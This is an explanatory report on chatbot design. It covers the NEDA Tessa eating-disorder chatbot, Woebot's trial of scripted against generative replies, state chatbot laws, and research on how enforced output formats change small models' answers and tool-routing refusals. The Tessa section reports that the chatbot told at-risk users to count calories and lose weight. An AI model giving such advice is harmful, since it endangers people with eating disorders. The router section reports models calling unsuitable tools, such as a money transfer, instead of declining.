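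Tessa also had few answers to users' questions. It asked people to commit to "NO FAT TALK" for a month, but when someone asked what that was, it had no explanation. When another user asked whether to eat when hungry or to have three meals and two snacks a day, Tessa sent the next item in the script, a chart for rating hunger.

The crisis module started nine times, or about once in 5,800 comments, but Chan and colleagues don't report how many of these were false alarms or how often replies went wrong overall. The team found only several minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user comments that arrived after March 10, 2020, when it had made many of its changes. This suggests that the revisions helped, but the team was judging its own scripts, had no fixed criteria for an error, and did not test whether different reviewers would flag the same replies. Errors were also harder to see because the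 replies were neutral. A reviewer might pass "Thanks for taking the time to think about this" after almost any answer, including one that called for help.

### The snack advice and the generative feature

In February 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity that had helped fund Tessa's development, began offering the chatbot on its website. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), it was for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, not for people who already seemed to have one. X2AI ran the service without charging NEDA. VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023) reports that the company had changed its name to Cass.

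Later that year Cass upgraded its chatbots. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the upgrade gave Tessa an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to write new responses. A company might want this because, in the transcripts, questions were among the things the scripted version handled worst. Chan and colleagues had also expected to move toward an AI-driven chatbot if the scripted one proved effective and produced enough transcripts to learn from.

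The first known complaint came in October 2022. Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders organization, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa advised her to choose snacks like fruit over an "unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Ostroff called the advice an example of "diet culture". It is ordinary nutrition advice, but dividing food into healthy and unhealthy can reinforce the thinking that sustains an eating disorder. The text soon disappeared from Tessa.

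Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, disagreed about most of what had happened with NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, and with Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who had helped lead the research team.

| Question | Rauws, for Cass | NEDA and the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the snack advice come from? | It was pre-scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI | Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team did not write it and it was not part of their program |
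| Who authorized the generative feature? | NEDA's contract covered it | Thompson said NEDA never heard of the change and would not have approved it |
| Was there an earlier problem with a generated answer in 2023? | Yes, and Cass fixed it as soon as NEDA reported it | Thompson did not know which incident he meant |

Rauws and Fitzsimmons-Craft could both be right about the snack advice. During the study, Tessa could send messages from X2AI's general platform that the researchers had not written, such as those in the crisis module. The snack text may have come from a similar source, though neither side has offered this explanation. If it did, the reply was prewritten, but the experts responsible for Tessa's content had never approved it. A charity in this position would need a list of every message the chatbot could send, including the vendor's standard ones.

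The contract question is harder to settle because neither Michigan Public nor The Wall Street Journal quotes the relevant clause. The contract could have permitted upgrades in general terms without anyone at NEDA realizing that an upgrade might allow Tessa to give replies that weren't prewritten.

### Dieting advice and the shutdown

In May 2023 news spread that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline, where volunteers had answered calls for more than 20 years. Thompson had told the volunteers in March that NEDA would "begin to pivot to the expanded use of AI-assisted technology" and had mentioned Tessa. NEDA later denied that the chatbot was replacing the helpline.

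The news prompted Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, to try Tessa. It told her that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week and recommended counting calories and weighing herself daily. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) notes that doctors may consider this advice generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but not for someone with a disorder such as anorexia. Like the scripted snack advice, the generated answer was unsuitable for the person who received it.

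Morris (2023) reports in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* that NEDA officials first said on social media that Maxwell's account was a lie, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30, less than a day after receiving the screenshots. Thompson said it would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all of its content.

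Rauws said Cass's generative feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its answers carried disclaimers, in this case advice to consult a healthcare provider. Neither safeguard addressed the problem, because reliable medical sources recommend gradual weight loss to many people.

By Cass's count, about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged that holiday weekend, or 0.1 percent, were unhealthy. The total includes users' messages and conversations about other topics, so the figure doesn't measure how often someone who asked about losing weight received dieting advice. It may have been quite often, since Alexis Conason, a psychologist who tried to reproduce Maxwell's results, got the same recommendation to lose 1 to 2 pounds a week. NEDA also said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaints to the organization, but this conflicts with Ostroff's complaint, which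 NEDA had passed on.

### Noticing that a restriction has gone

Until the shutdown, NEDA believed Tessa was still running on the original closed system. Fitzsimmons-Craft said that "by design" it "couldn't go off the rails", which was true of the version her team had tested. For several months, NEDA was offering visitors a chatbot that had lost its most important safety feature.

The researchers already had evidence that updates could cause faults in Tessa. In January 2020 they introduced a system-wide reminder for users who had not entered an ID, and afterward some people could not stop Tessa from messaging them, even by typing "STOP". Chan and colleagues recommend regular transcript reviews even for a finished chatbot, because any change can cause new faults. Their own reviews took no more than 60 hours over six months, plus time for meetings and repairs. At the same reading speed, the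 25,000 messages from the holiday weekend would have taken one person 10 to 12 hours.

A chatbot is much easier to check when its responses are fixed. A program can compare every message the chatbot sends with the list of approved texts, ignoring details such as the user's name. Any message not on the list means that something has changed, even if its content is harmless. NEDA could also have asked Tessa the same few questions every week, such as how to lose weight, and looked for new answers. Comparing every message requires access to the transcripts, so the customer's contract should guarantee that access and require the vendor to announce updates.

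App developers who rely on a phone's built-in model face a milder version of this problem when the phone's maker updates the model. It is milder because the developers' own code still determines whether users see the model's text or a prewritten answer.

### Scripts and generation compared at Woebot

Tessa's history partly supports using scripted replies in mental health. Scripts let clinicians check the wording in advance, and they make a trial more informative because later users receive the same texts as the participants did. A generative chatbot may write something that nobody in its trial saw. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites research in which widely used language models responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts, with the worst results on delusions. But a generative model can take account of what someone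 has just written, which Tessa's scripts often failed to do.

Woebot Health, which makes the therapy chatbot Woebot, compared the two approaches directly in an October 2023 experiment (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*). The company randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a generative or a rules-based version for two weeks. People who had recently attempted suicide or had a plan to do so could not take part.

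Both versions led users through the same exercises, such as challenging a negative thought or writing down three things they were grateful for. In the generative version, pre-GPT-4 OpenAI models wrote the replies within these exercises. A classifier checked each message for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or others and kept any it flagged from reaching the model. Another classifier detected off-topic messages and directed the user back to the exercise. The prompt prohibited diagnoses and medical advice, and further filters checked the model's text before the user saw it.

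| Measure (averages, except the last row) | Generative | Rules-based |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24 |
| Bond with the chatbot after two weeks, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |
| Problems restated correctly, according to the user | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |

The last row shows the clearest difference. After a user described a problem, Woebot summarized it and asked whether the summary was right. The rules-based version had to assign each problem to a category and was wrong almost a third of the time, while the generative version could rephrase the details. This is a modest advantage. In the published example, a user mentions a stressful day and feeling depressed, and Woebot replies that the stress seems to have left them feeling down. A user can easily agree with such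 a summary without being helped by the conversation.

Members of the study team then read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. They noted four undesirable replies that broke none of these rules. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written a message in Spanish. The fourth told someone who had said only that they felt hungover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". This is the same mistake as Tessa's praise for harmful answers, except that a model generated this reply during the conversation.

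A perfect score on 2,207 replies does not rule out rare failures. A chatbot that breaks a rule on average once in 1,000 replies, about the rate Cass reported for unhealthy messages, would still have about an 11 percent chance (0.999^2207) of producing 2,207 replies without a violation. The trial is good evidence that violations were uncommon under these conditions, but a service with thousands of users might still have them every week.

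Campellone and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to establish differences between the groups and too short to reveal longer-term effects. They don't report whether users' depression or anxiety improved, and they all worked for the company. The trial also tested generated text inside a tightly controlled program, so its results don't apply to a chatbot that writes freely on any subject.

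When participants guessed which version they had used, 66 percent of the generative group were right, compared with 34 percent of the rules-based group. If everyone guessed, about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative version. Users apparently couldn't tell scripted from generated text, so NEDA could hardly have relied on visitors to notice that Tessa had changed.

Woebot never brought either version of this product to market. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that the company announced it would retire its existing app on June 30, 2025. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework* interprets the closure as a sign of regulatory uncertainty and of a broader preference for generative systems. In Aguilar's *What happened to Woebot?* (2025), Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's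 requirements, which had been a problem even before the company began working on generative AI. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether scripts serve users well.

Scripted chatbots are still used for eating disorders. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one that organizations in both countries have offered to the public. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* describes another, which guides people on treatment waitlists through a single 30-minute session. A short session on a set topic gives users fewer chances to write something the script doesn't cover.

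### What the law exempts

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, regulates companion chatbots. Among other duties, operators must maintain a protocol that prevents content about suicide and refers users at risk to crisis services. The law, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions.

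None of the law's three exemptions is for chatbots that send only approved replies. The first is for bots used only for customer service and certain other business purposes, which would cover a bank's support bot whether or not it generates its own replies. The second is for some stand-alone voice assistants. The third is for video game characters whose replies relate only to the game and which cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Because this exemption restricts topics and not who writes the words, a game character could generate every sentence and still qualify. An earlier draft exempted only customer service bots, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, so legislators widened the list without adding bots limited to scripted replies.

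A fully scripted chatbot might still fall outside the law if a court found that its responses were not adaptive. Tessa's original version would have been a difficult case, since it held eight conversations with each user and adjusted some replies to the tone of the user's answers.

Under the Utah law reproduced in AGORA's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025), a chatbot counts as a mental health chatbot only if it uses generative AI, and technology that "only" provides scripted output is exempt. A service like Tessa could lose this exemption if a single update added generative AI. If the vendor didn't announce the update, the charity offering the service might not know that new legal duties applied.

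A second California law, SB 1119, addresses updates directly. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, it keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, and most of its requirements apply from July 2027. Operators that admit children will have to assess the risks before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. They must also take reasonable measures to stop it encouraging disordered eating in children. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) defines a substantial modification as any update that "materially changes its functionality or performance", which would probably include adding generated answers to a scripted bot. The duty falls on whoever makes the chatbot available to users. For a service like Tessa, that could mean the charity whose website offers it or the vendor that runs it, and the vendor may be the only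 one that knows about an update.

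## How a required format changed a calendar assistant's answers

A list of approved texts, like the one Tessa started with, controls what users can read. A required format such as JSON, which lets a program read the answer, still leaves the content to the model. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found that the content often changes when software enforces the format on small models. In the most striking experiment, a model filled in 91.5 percent of calendar entries correctly when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 48 percent when the software enforced it with a mask.

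### Measuring the constraint tax

Ray's main experiment used three models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion. Each model answered 1,000 computer-generated problems in five ways: with step-by-step reasoning, with the answer alone, with brief reasoning before the answer, in JSON that the prompt requested, and in JSON that a mask enforced. The main finding comes from comparing only the two JSON conditions, which account for 6,000 of the 15,000 outputs. The enforced format had a single field for the answer, with no room for working.

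Ray calls the accuracy that a model loses this way the constraint tax:

tax = max(0, baseline accuracy − constrained accuracy).

For the calendar entries, the tax is 91.5 − 48.0 = 43.5 percentage points. The formula sets the tax to zero when a constraint improves accuracy, so averaging taxes can overstate the harm. In the main experiment, the two Qwen models lost 11.9 and 20.0 points, while SmolLM2 gained about 6. The three taxes average 10.6 points, but average accuracy fell by 8.7.

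| Share of outputs | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a valid format | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in a valid format | 49.5% | 88.9% |

An app can only use answers in a valid format, and the mask barely changed the share of requests that got a valid, correct answer. It mainly turned invalid outputs into valid but wrong ones. Without the mask, about 385 of 1,000 outputs were invalid, so a program would have rejected them and could have tried again or asked the user. With the mask, almost every output was valid, and valid but wrong answers rose from 495 to 889. A developer who monitored only the format would have seen a large improvement.

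The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Ray's figures imply that SmolLM2's rate of right answers in a valid format rose from about 3 percent when the prompt requested JSON to 18.7 percent with the mask. The larger Qwen model's rate fell from about 24 to 11.7 percent.

The results also varied by task.

| Task | Right when requested, in any format | Right and valid when requested | Right when enforced |
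|---|---|---|---|
| Count balls after adding some and removing others | 32.2% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Join the last letters of several words | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Say who holds a key after two swaps | 29.0% | 29.0% | 16.5% |
| Work out whether a logical statement is true | 36.8% | 27.2% | 33.3% |
| Choose a calendar tool and its arguments | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ball-counting problems suggest one reason for the lost accuracy. When the prompt requested JSON, two-thirds of the outputs broke the format, and 43 percent of those contained the right answer, compared with 10 percent of the outputs that kept to it. Perhaps the models often worked through the sum before answering when they ignored the format, whereas a single answer field left no room for that. The comparison is rough because some models broke the format more often than others.

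These models were too weak for such problems in either condition. Random guessing would get half of the true-or-false problems right, and the models got about a third. A larger model from the same family, with 3 billion parameters, did better, but its accuracy still fell from 39.0 to 23.7 percent when Ray enforced the format.

### The half-hour meeting that became three hours

The calendar experiment is closer to what a phone assistant does, and the model did well. Ray gave the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 200 requests to schedule a meeting. For each one, the model had to produce a tool call with a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. The prompt stated everything except the title, which Ray did not score, so the model mostly had to copy values into the right fields.

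Every output was valid in both conditions, and generating it took about the same time, 1.63 seconds when requested and 1.69 when enforced.

| Result for 200 requests | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| All scored fields right | 183 | 96 |
| Only the duration wrong | 8 | 102 |
| Only the topic wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Several fields wrong | 2 | 2 |

In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. With the mask, the model got the date, time, attendee and topic right but wrote `"duration_minutes": 180`. The schema required only a whole number of at least 1, and 180 minutes is an ordinary length for a meeting, so a calendar app would accept this and block three hours of both people's day.

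Ordinary code could catch this error by checking whether the duration appears in the request. This wouldn't work for "half an hour" or "until lunch", but the app could show the duration prominently and ask the user to confirm it.

### Limited capacity or a fault in the number field

With the mask, all 104 faulty entries had the wrong duration, and 2 of them also had the wrong topic. The date, start time and attendee were always right. Without the mask, the topic was wrong in at least 7 entries. These results don't fit Ray's explanation that a small model has little capacity to spare, so following a format competes with solving the problem. A general shortage of capacity would be unlikely to improve the topic while making the duration much worse. It would predict mistakes in several fields, and more of them as the entry gets longer.

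The duration was the only field that held a bare number. JSON puts text, including the dates and times in this schema, between quotation marks, so the model writes a quotation mark before it commits to any content. A number starts with its first digit. If the mask prevented the model from writing a space after the colon, for example, the model would have to choose that digit in an unfamiliar position. This is a guess, but it fits the example, because "180" is wrong from the first digit. A model that merely failed to stop after "30" might have written "300" instead.

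The mask shouldn't have changed anything in this experiment, because all 200 outputs were already valid without it. If the software always picks the most probable token and that token is allowed, blocking other tokens doesn't change the choice. An ideal mask would therefore have produced the same outputs, including the 183 right ones. If the software picks tokens at random, Nguyen and colleagues' proof applies, so the mask can't make any right answer it permits less likely.

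Something else must therefore have differed between the two conditions. The prompts may not have been identical, or the mask may have been stricter than the schema. Constrained decoding software can require a particular field order or spacing, even though a program reading the JSON would accept others.

If the errors come from how the software handles numbers, a second number field, such as how many people will attend, should go wrong too. Putting the duration in quotation marks should remove most of the errors, and different decoding software might remove them without any change to the schema. These predictions are easy to test, but Ray did not test any of them on the calendar task. A list of permitted durations, such as 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes, would at least rule out 180, though the model could still choose the wrong duration from the list.

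Numeric answers can't explain all of Ray's results. On the key problems, where the answer is a name, accuracy still fell from 29.0 to 16.5 percent with the mask, although 98.7 percent of the outputs were valid without it. Limited capacity doesn't explain everything either, since SmolLM2 gained accuracy with the mask and is about as small as the larger Qwen model in the main experiment. Ray attributes this gain to SmolLM2's weak results without the mask, but SmolLM2's accuracy also depended on which of two decoding programs Ray used, while the Qwen models' results were stable.

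The calendar result is therefore good evidence that one combination of model, schema and software failed badly, but weak evidence that enforcing a format generally halves the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A developer could find such a fault by running the same few hundred requests with and without the mask and comparing the results field by field.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

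The debate about formats goes back to 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models solved fewer problems when they had to reason inside a JSON schema. Many researchers blamed constrained decoding. The company dottxt, which makes constrained decoding software, replied that the comparison was unfair.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separately measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it. The study tested six downloadable models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on math, science and logic problems. Each model received an ordinary prompt, a prompt that requested a format such as JSON or XML, and the same request with a mask that enforced the format. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Most answers became shorter when the prompt requested a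 format, and right answers most often became wrong where the length changed most. Several recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) describes the standard view as being that enforcing a format does little harm, but points out two limits. A mask also determines where an output ends, so the 1.6 points combine two effects. And *The Format Tax* excluded tool calls, where a constraint can determine which answers a model can give, not just how it writes them. For instance, a list of tool names can make a model less likely to decline when no tool fits. Ray's calendar entries are tool calls too, so the 1.6-point average is weak evidence of how enforcement affects them.

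Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They gave six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters competition math problems. Asking for JSON lowered scores by 3.1 points on average, much as in *The Format Tax*, but enforcing it lowered them by another 19.7. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 45.6 percent of the problems with an ordinary prompt, 41.4 percent when asked for JSON, and only 15.0 percent with the mask.

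The choice of models and tasks may account for part of the gap. In *The Format Tax*, too, the smallest model lost 11.9 points on math when asked for JSON and 22.8 when forced to produce it, far more than the overall averages. Lee and colleagues also found that their marking software failed to recognize right answers written in unusual notation. When they used a language model to mark the math problems instead, the measured loss from formatting fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

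Both comparisons count a right answer even if its format is broken, which favors requesting a format in the prompt over enforcing it with a mask. In *The Format Tax*, 55.7 percent of outputs were valid with a request and 92.2 percent with a mask. An app that needs valid JSON would probably have gotten more usable answers with the mask, despite the slightly lower accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues marked an answer wrong if a program couldn't read it. They found that, with the same prompt and format, enforcing the format scored as well as or better than only asking for it, across models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The most consistent gains came from masks that contained information about the answer. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the mask allowed only four-letter answers. In another, the mask allowed only whole numbers from 0 to 999.

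### A grammar that helped with shell commands

Masks are especially helpful when a model tends to choose the right action but write it incorrectly. NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* tested this with commands for Bash, a program that runs typed instructions, such as those for finding or deleting files. A single misplaced symbol often makes Bash reject a command. NVIDIA's software converted each command's help text into a grammar that listed the command's options and the kind of value each one takes.

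In one task, a model with 360 million parameters had to encode a file with the `openssl` program. After writing the program's name, the model gave the highest score to the token "2", which would have made the command invalid. The grammar blocked that token, and the model instead wrote `openssl base64` and completed the task.

Across 13 small models and 299 tasks, the average success rate rose from 62.5 to 75.2 percent. A model with 0.6 billion parameters improved most, from 16.7 to 59.2 percent, while one with 3 billion gained only 1 point. If a second program found a syntax error in the constrained command, the model received the error message and tried again without the grammar. These retries account for some of the gain, but NVIDIA doesn't report how much.

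Across all combinations of model and task, the new method fixed 676 failures but broke 181 commands that had worked before, about 7 percent of the earlier successes. Some grammars were incomplete, and others ruled out an approach the model was good at. The average success rate on loops and chains of commands fell from 69.4 to 69.0 percent.

A grammar for a shell command supplies facts that a small model may not know, such as which options exist, while a JSON schema with one answer field contains almost no information about the answer to a math problem. This helps explain why masks did well here and badly in some of the other tests.

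But a grammar can also make mistakes more dangerous. In another of NVIDIA's examples, a user asked a model to delete the files named in a list. The model was about to end its command too early, which would have caused a syntax error, and the grammar made it continue with a command that can delete them. If the model had misunderstood the request, the syntax error would have protected the files.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

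If a format leaves no room for working, a developer can let the model reason in ordinary text and impose the format later, which Ray calls "reason free, constrain late". The delayed-formatting result in the calendar experiment is not evidence that this helps. Ordinary code produced that version by rewriting the answers the model had given when asked for JSON, so it had to match their score of 91.5 percent.

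Better evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which Ray gave four models 20 problems of each kind. The models gave a right answer in a valid format 24.5 percent of the time when asked for JSON and 26.8 percent when forced to answer at once. The rate rose to 36.5 percent when the schema had an extra field for reasoning, and to 40.7 percent when the models reasoned freely before formatting their answers. With about 400 outputs per condition, each figure could be off by about 5 points, so the experiment shows that letting the models reason helps, but not whether the reasoning should go inside or outside the JSON.

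Lee and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly by having models answer in ordinary text first and then rewrite the answer in the required format. In 42 of 72 comparisons, this was significantly more accurate than answering directly in the format, and in 2 it was less accurate. It also used roughly twice as many tokens.

Reddy and colleagues call their version draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes a draft without a mask, and the software adds this draft to the prompt. The model then writes the final output with a mask.

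In their example, the model has to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and reply in JSON with only an answer field. When it has to answer at once, it writes 27, the result of the first step, dividing 81 by 3. With a draft that works through the remaining steps, it writes the correct answer, 14.

Reddy and colleagues explain the benefit with the quantity *Z* from the earlier bank example, which is the total probability the model gives to allowed tokens before masking. They measure the distortion at each step as log(1/*Z*) and add up the steps. If a model would rather begin with "The answer is" than with a brace, *Z* might be 0.01 and the distortion 4.6, using natural logarithms. After a complete draft, the model might expect JSON to come next, so *Z* might be 0.9 and the distortion only 0.1. (These values of *Z* are invented.)

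A forced brace does harm only because the model then has to continue from a beginning it would rarely have written. In the experiments, higher values of *Z* tended to go with right answers, but this alone doesn't prove that less distortion caused them, because a draft raises *Z* and also gives the model room to work out the answer.

Drafting first raised the share of correct answers in a valid format from 32.9 to 43.5 percent, averaged over six models and four problem sets. The next table shows the results and the added time for the competition math problems.

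| Model size (parameters) | Format enforced directly | Draft first | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.2% | 13.8% | 36% |
| 1.5 billion | 14.8% | 34.6% | 46% |
| 3 billion | 31.4% | 44.2% | 21% |
| 7 billion | 37.8% | 53.6% | 13% |

Reddy and colleagues measured these times on a powerful server processor that handled many problems at once. A phone usually serves one person, who has to wait for the draft. If a phone writes 20 tokens per second, a calendar entry of 40 tokens takes 2 seconds, and a draft of 100 tokens adds another 5. That is a long wait for copying a duration into a field, but a reasonable one for a question that requires several steps.

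Part of the gain also comes from letting the model write more. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same 600-token limit, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's advantage from drafting shrank to 3.4 points, with scores of 17.4 percent with drafting and 14.0 percent without. The limit left only 300 tokens for each stage, which is tight for competition math. With 900 tokens in total, drafting still more than doubled the 1-billion-parameter model's score, from 6.4 to 15.8 percent.

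The second stage rarely corrects a wrong draft, doing so at most 3.3 percent of the time. It also turns between 16 and 27 percent of correct drafts into wrong final answers, depending on the model. Where the draft states its answer in a predictable place, ordinary code could copy it into the JSON and avoid these errors.

Reasoning and formatting in a single reply takes less computation. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produces a certain token, then the software switches the mask on. This adds only 10 to 20 tokens to a reply that already includes reasoning. In their later experiments, the software switched the mask on when the model tried to end its reply, so the model finished reasoning before it had to write any JSON.

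An app can also ask for JSON, check the result and use the mask to enforce the format only if the check fails, with the failed attempt as the draft. In Ray's calendar experiment, all 200 entries would have passed the check, so the app would have kept the 91.5 percent accuracy without any second attempts. Those 200 include the 17 entries with mistakes, and to catch them the app would still need to compare each entry with the request or show it to the user.

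## Whether a restricted tool router still declines

An assistant with tools for the weather, restaurants and bank transfers needs a router, a model that reads each request and names the right tool. When no tool fits, the router should answer "None", and the assistant can then apologize or pass the request to a person.

A router that always picks a tool makes a selection error on every request its tools don't cover. Calling a weather service for a legal question wastes little more than time. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more dangerous example, in which a user asks for a refund but the only available tool transfers money. If the model calls it, the user may pay a second time.

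Small models often write tool names that don't exist, so developers use a mask to limit them to listed names. The constraint tax on the calendar entries came from filling in a call, but limiting the names also affects whether the model makes a call at all. *The Format Tax*, by Lee and colleagues, leaves this case out, but *Repair, Not Improvement*, by a different Lee, tests it.

### Three ways to answer the same request

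Lee used MetaTool, a public test set in which each request, such as a user asking for a Sudoku puzzle, appears twice, each time with a list of ten tools. One list includes the right tool. The other contains ten different tools, none of which fits, so the right answer is "None".

The experiment used 200 pairs of items in both English and Korean. In the Korean version, the user's request was in Korean, but the tool names and instructions stayed in English. Three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, answered all 400 items in each language five times under each of three conditions, for a total of 36,000 requests. The prompt was identical in all three conditions and told the model to answer "None" if no tool applied.

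| Condition | What the model could write |
|---|---|
| Free answer | Up to 256 tokens, including an explanation |
| One-line answer | Anything, but the software stopped it at the first line break |
| Listed answer | One line, with a mask that allowed only the ten tool names and "None" |

Comparing free answers with one-line answers shows the effect of cutting the answer short, and comparing one-line answers with listed answers shows the effect of the mask alone. Comparing free answers with listed answers measures both effects together, which is what a developer gets by switching on constrained decoding.

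A program scored each answer by searching it for tool names and the word "None". To decline correctly, the model had to write "None" before any tool name. To select correctly, it had to name only the right tool, before any "None". An answer that named two or more tools was wrong.

### More correct tools, fewer correct refusals

The table shows how often the models declined correctly when no tool fitted, and how often they chose the right tool when one did.

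| Model and language | Declined correctly: free | One-line | Listed | Right tool: free | One-line | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 16.5% | 43.0% |
| 0.6 billion, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | 18.5% | 6.0% | 38.5% |
| 1.7 billion, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 34.0% | 45.0% |
| 1.7 billion, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | 30.9% | 30.5% | 41.0% |
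| 4 billion, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 72.5% |
| 4 billion, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | 6.0% | 55.2% | 68.7% |

In English, restricting the smallest model's one-line answer to the listed options raised correct tool selection from 16.5 to 43.0 percent but cut correct declining from 59.0 to 35.5 percent. The model called a tool for almost two-thirds of the requests that no tool fitted, even though "none" was always on the list.

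Restricting the router to the list reduced how often it correctly declined by as much as 29.5 points compared with free answers. The drop was statistically clear in four of the six rows, and no row showed a clear gain. Tool selection improved in all six.

The largest model's tool selection in English rose from 12.9 percent with free answers to 72.5 percent with the list, and most of this gain came from stopping the model after one line. Its free answers often named several tools, which counted as wrong. Stopping after one line raised tool selection to 66.6 percent without changing how often the model declined correctly. Adding the mask raised tool selection by another 5.9 points but lowered correct declining by 8.8 points.

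Whether the list helps overall depends on coverage. For the smallest model in English, switching from free answers to the list gains 17.0 points on requests that a tool fits and loses 29.5 points on the others. With coverage *c*, the list increases the share of requests handled correctly if

17.0 × *c* > 29.5 × (1 − *c*),

which is true when coverage is above about 63 percent. At 80 percent coverage, the share would rise from 33.8 to 41.5 percent. A developer who looked only at this total would see an improvement, although the router now called a tool for most of the requests it should have declined.

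The differences between conditions are more reliable than the percentages. Only the prompts without a fitting tool contained worked examples with the answer "None", two in each. Without this hint, the models would probably decline less often. Lee also ran everything on one set of decoding software, and other software may give different results.

### Unreadable answers in Korean

In Korean, the smallest model's results seem to contradict the English result. Stopping the model after one line lowered correct declining by 20.0 points, and adding the list raised it by 19.5, nearly back to its level with free answers. The list would therefore appear to improve declining if it were compared only with the one-line condition.

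The smallest model's one-line output often contained neither a tool name nor "None". In a single run in Korean, this happened in 65 percent of outputs. Restricting the model to the approved list forced it to write one or the other, which improved its scores both for declining and for choosing tools.

Across all models and languages, the list turned 698 wrong one-line answers into correct refusals, counting each run separately. Of these answers, 545 had been unreadable and 153 had been readable but wrong. The model had not made the right decision in any of the 698 cases and lost the point only because it wrote a tool name before "None". Lee concludes that the list repairs the output without improving the model's judgment. Lee's percentages also imply that the list turned about 1,180 correct refusals into wrong answers.

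This explanation is less certain across a wider set of models. Lee compared one-line and listed answers for 16 models and found that the list tended to help models that were poor at declining and hurt those that were good at it. This effect did not measurably depend on whether a model's mistakes had been unreadable or readable but wrong. The list may therefore have helped some models simply because they had more errors to correct.

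Ordinary code could have fixed the 545 unreadable answers without a mask by treating each one as "None". Lee's figures allow a rough comparison for the smallest model in English over the 400 items.

| Result for 400 requests | One-line answer, with unreadable output treated as "None" | Listed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the right tool | 33 | 86 |
| Wrong calls | At most 55 | At least 129 |

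Without the mask, the router would do less than half as much useful work but make far fewer wrong calls. Which is better depends on how much worse a wrong call is than handing the request over.

### How a mask turns a refusal into a tool call

Suppose a user asks a legal question, and the router's tools include one called `weather`. The numbers below are invented probabilities for the start of the model's answer.

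| Start of the answer | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal in the model's own words | 45% | 0% |
| "weather" | 30% | 55% |
| "None" | 25% | 45% |

Before masking, the model assigns a 70 percent probability to declining, split between two responses. The mask blocks the more likely one. The allowed answers have a total probability *Z* of 0.55, and dividing by it raises "weather" to about 55 percent and "None" to about 45. If the software always picks the most probable option, as in Lee's experiment, the router switches from declining to checking the weather. If it samples according to these probabilities, the chance of declining falls from 70 to about 45 percent.

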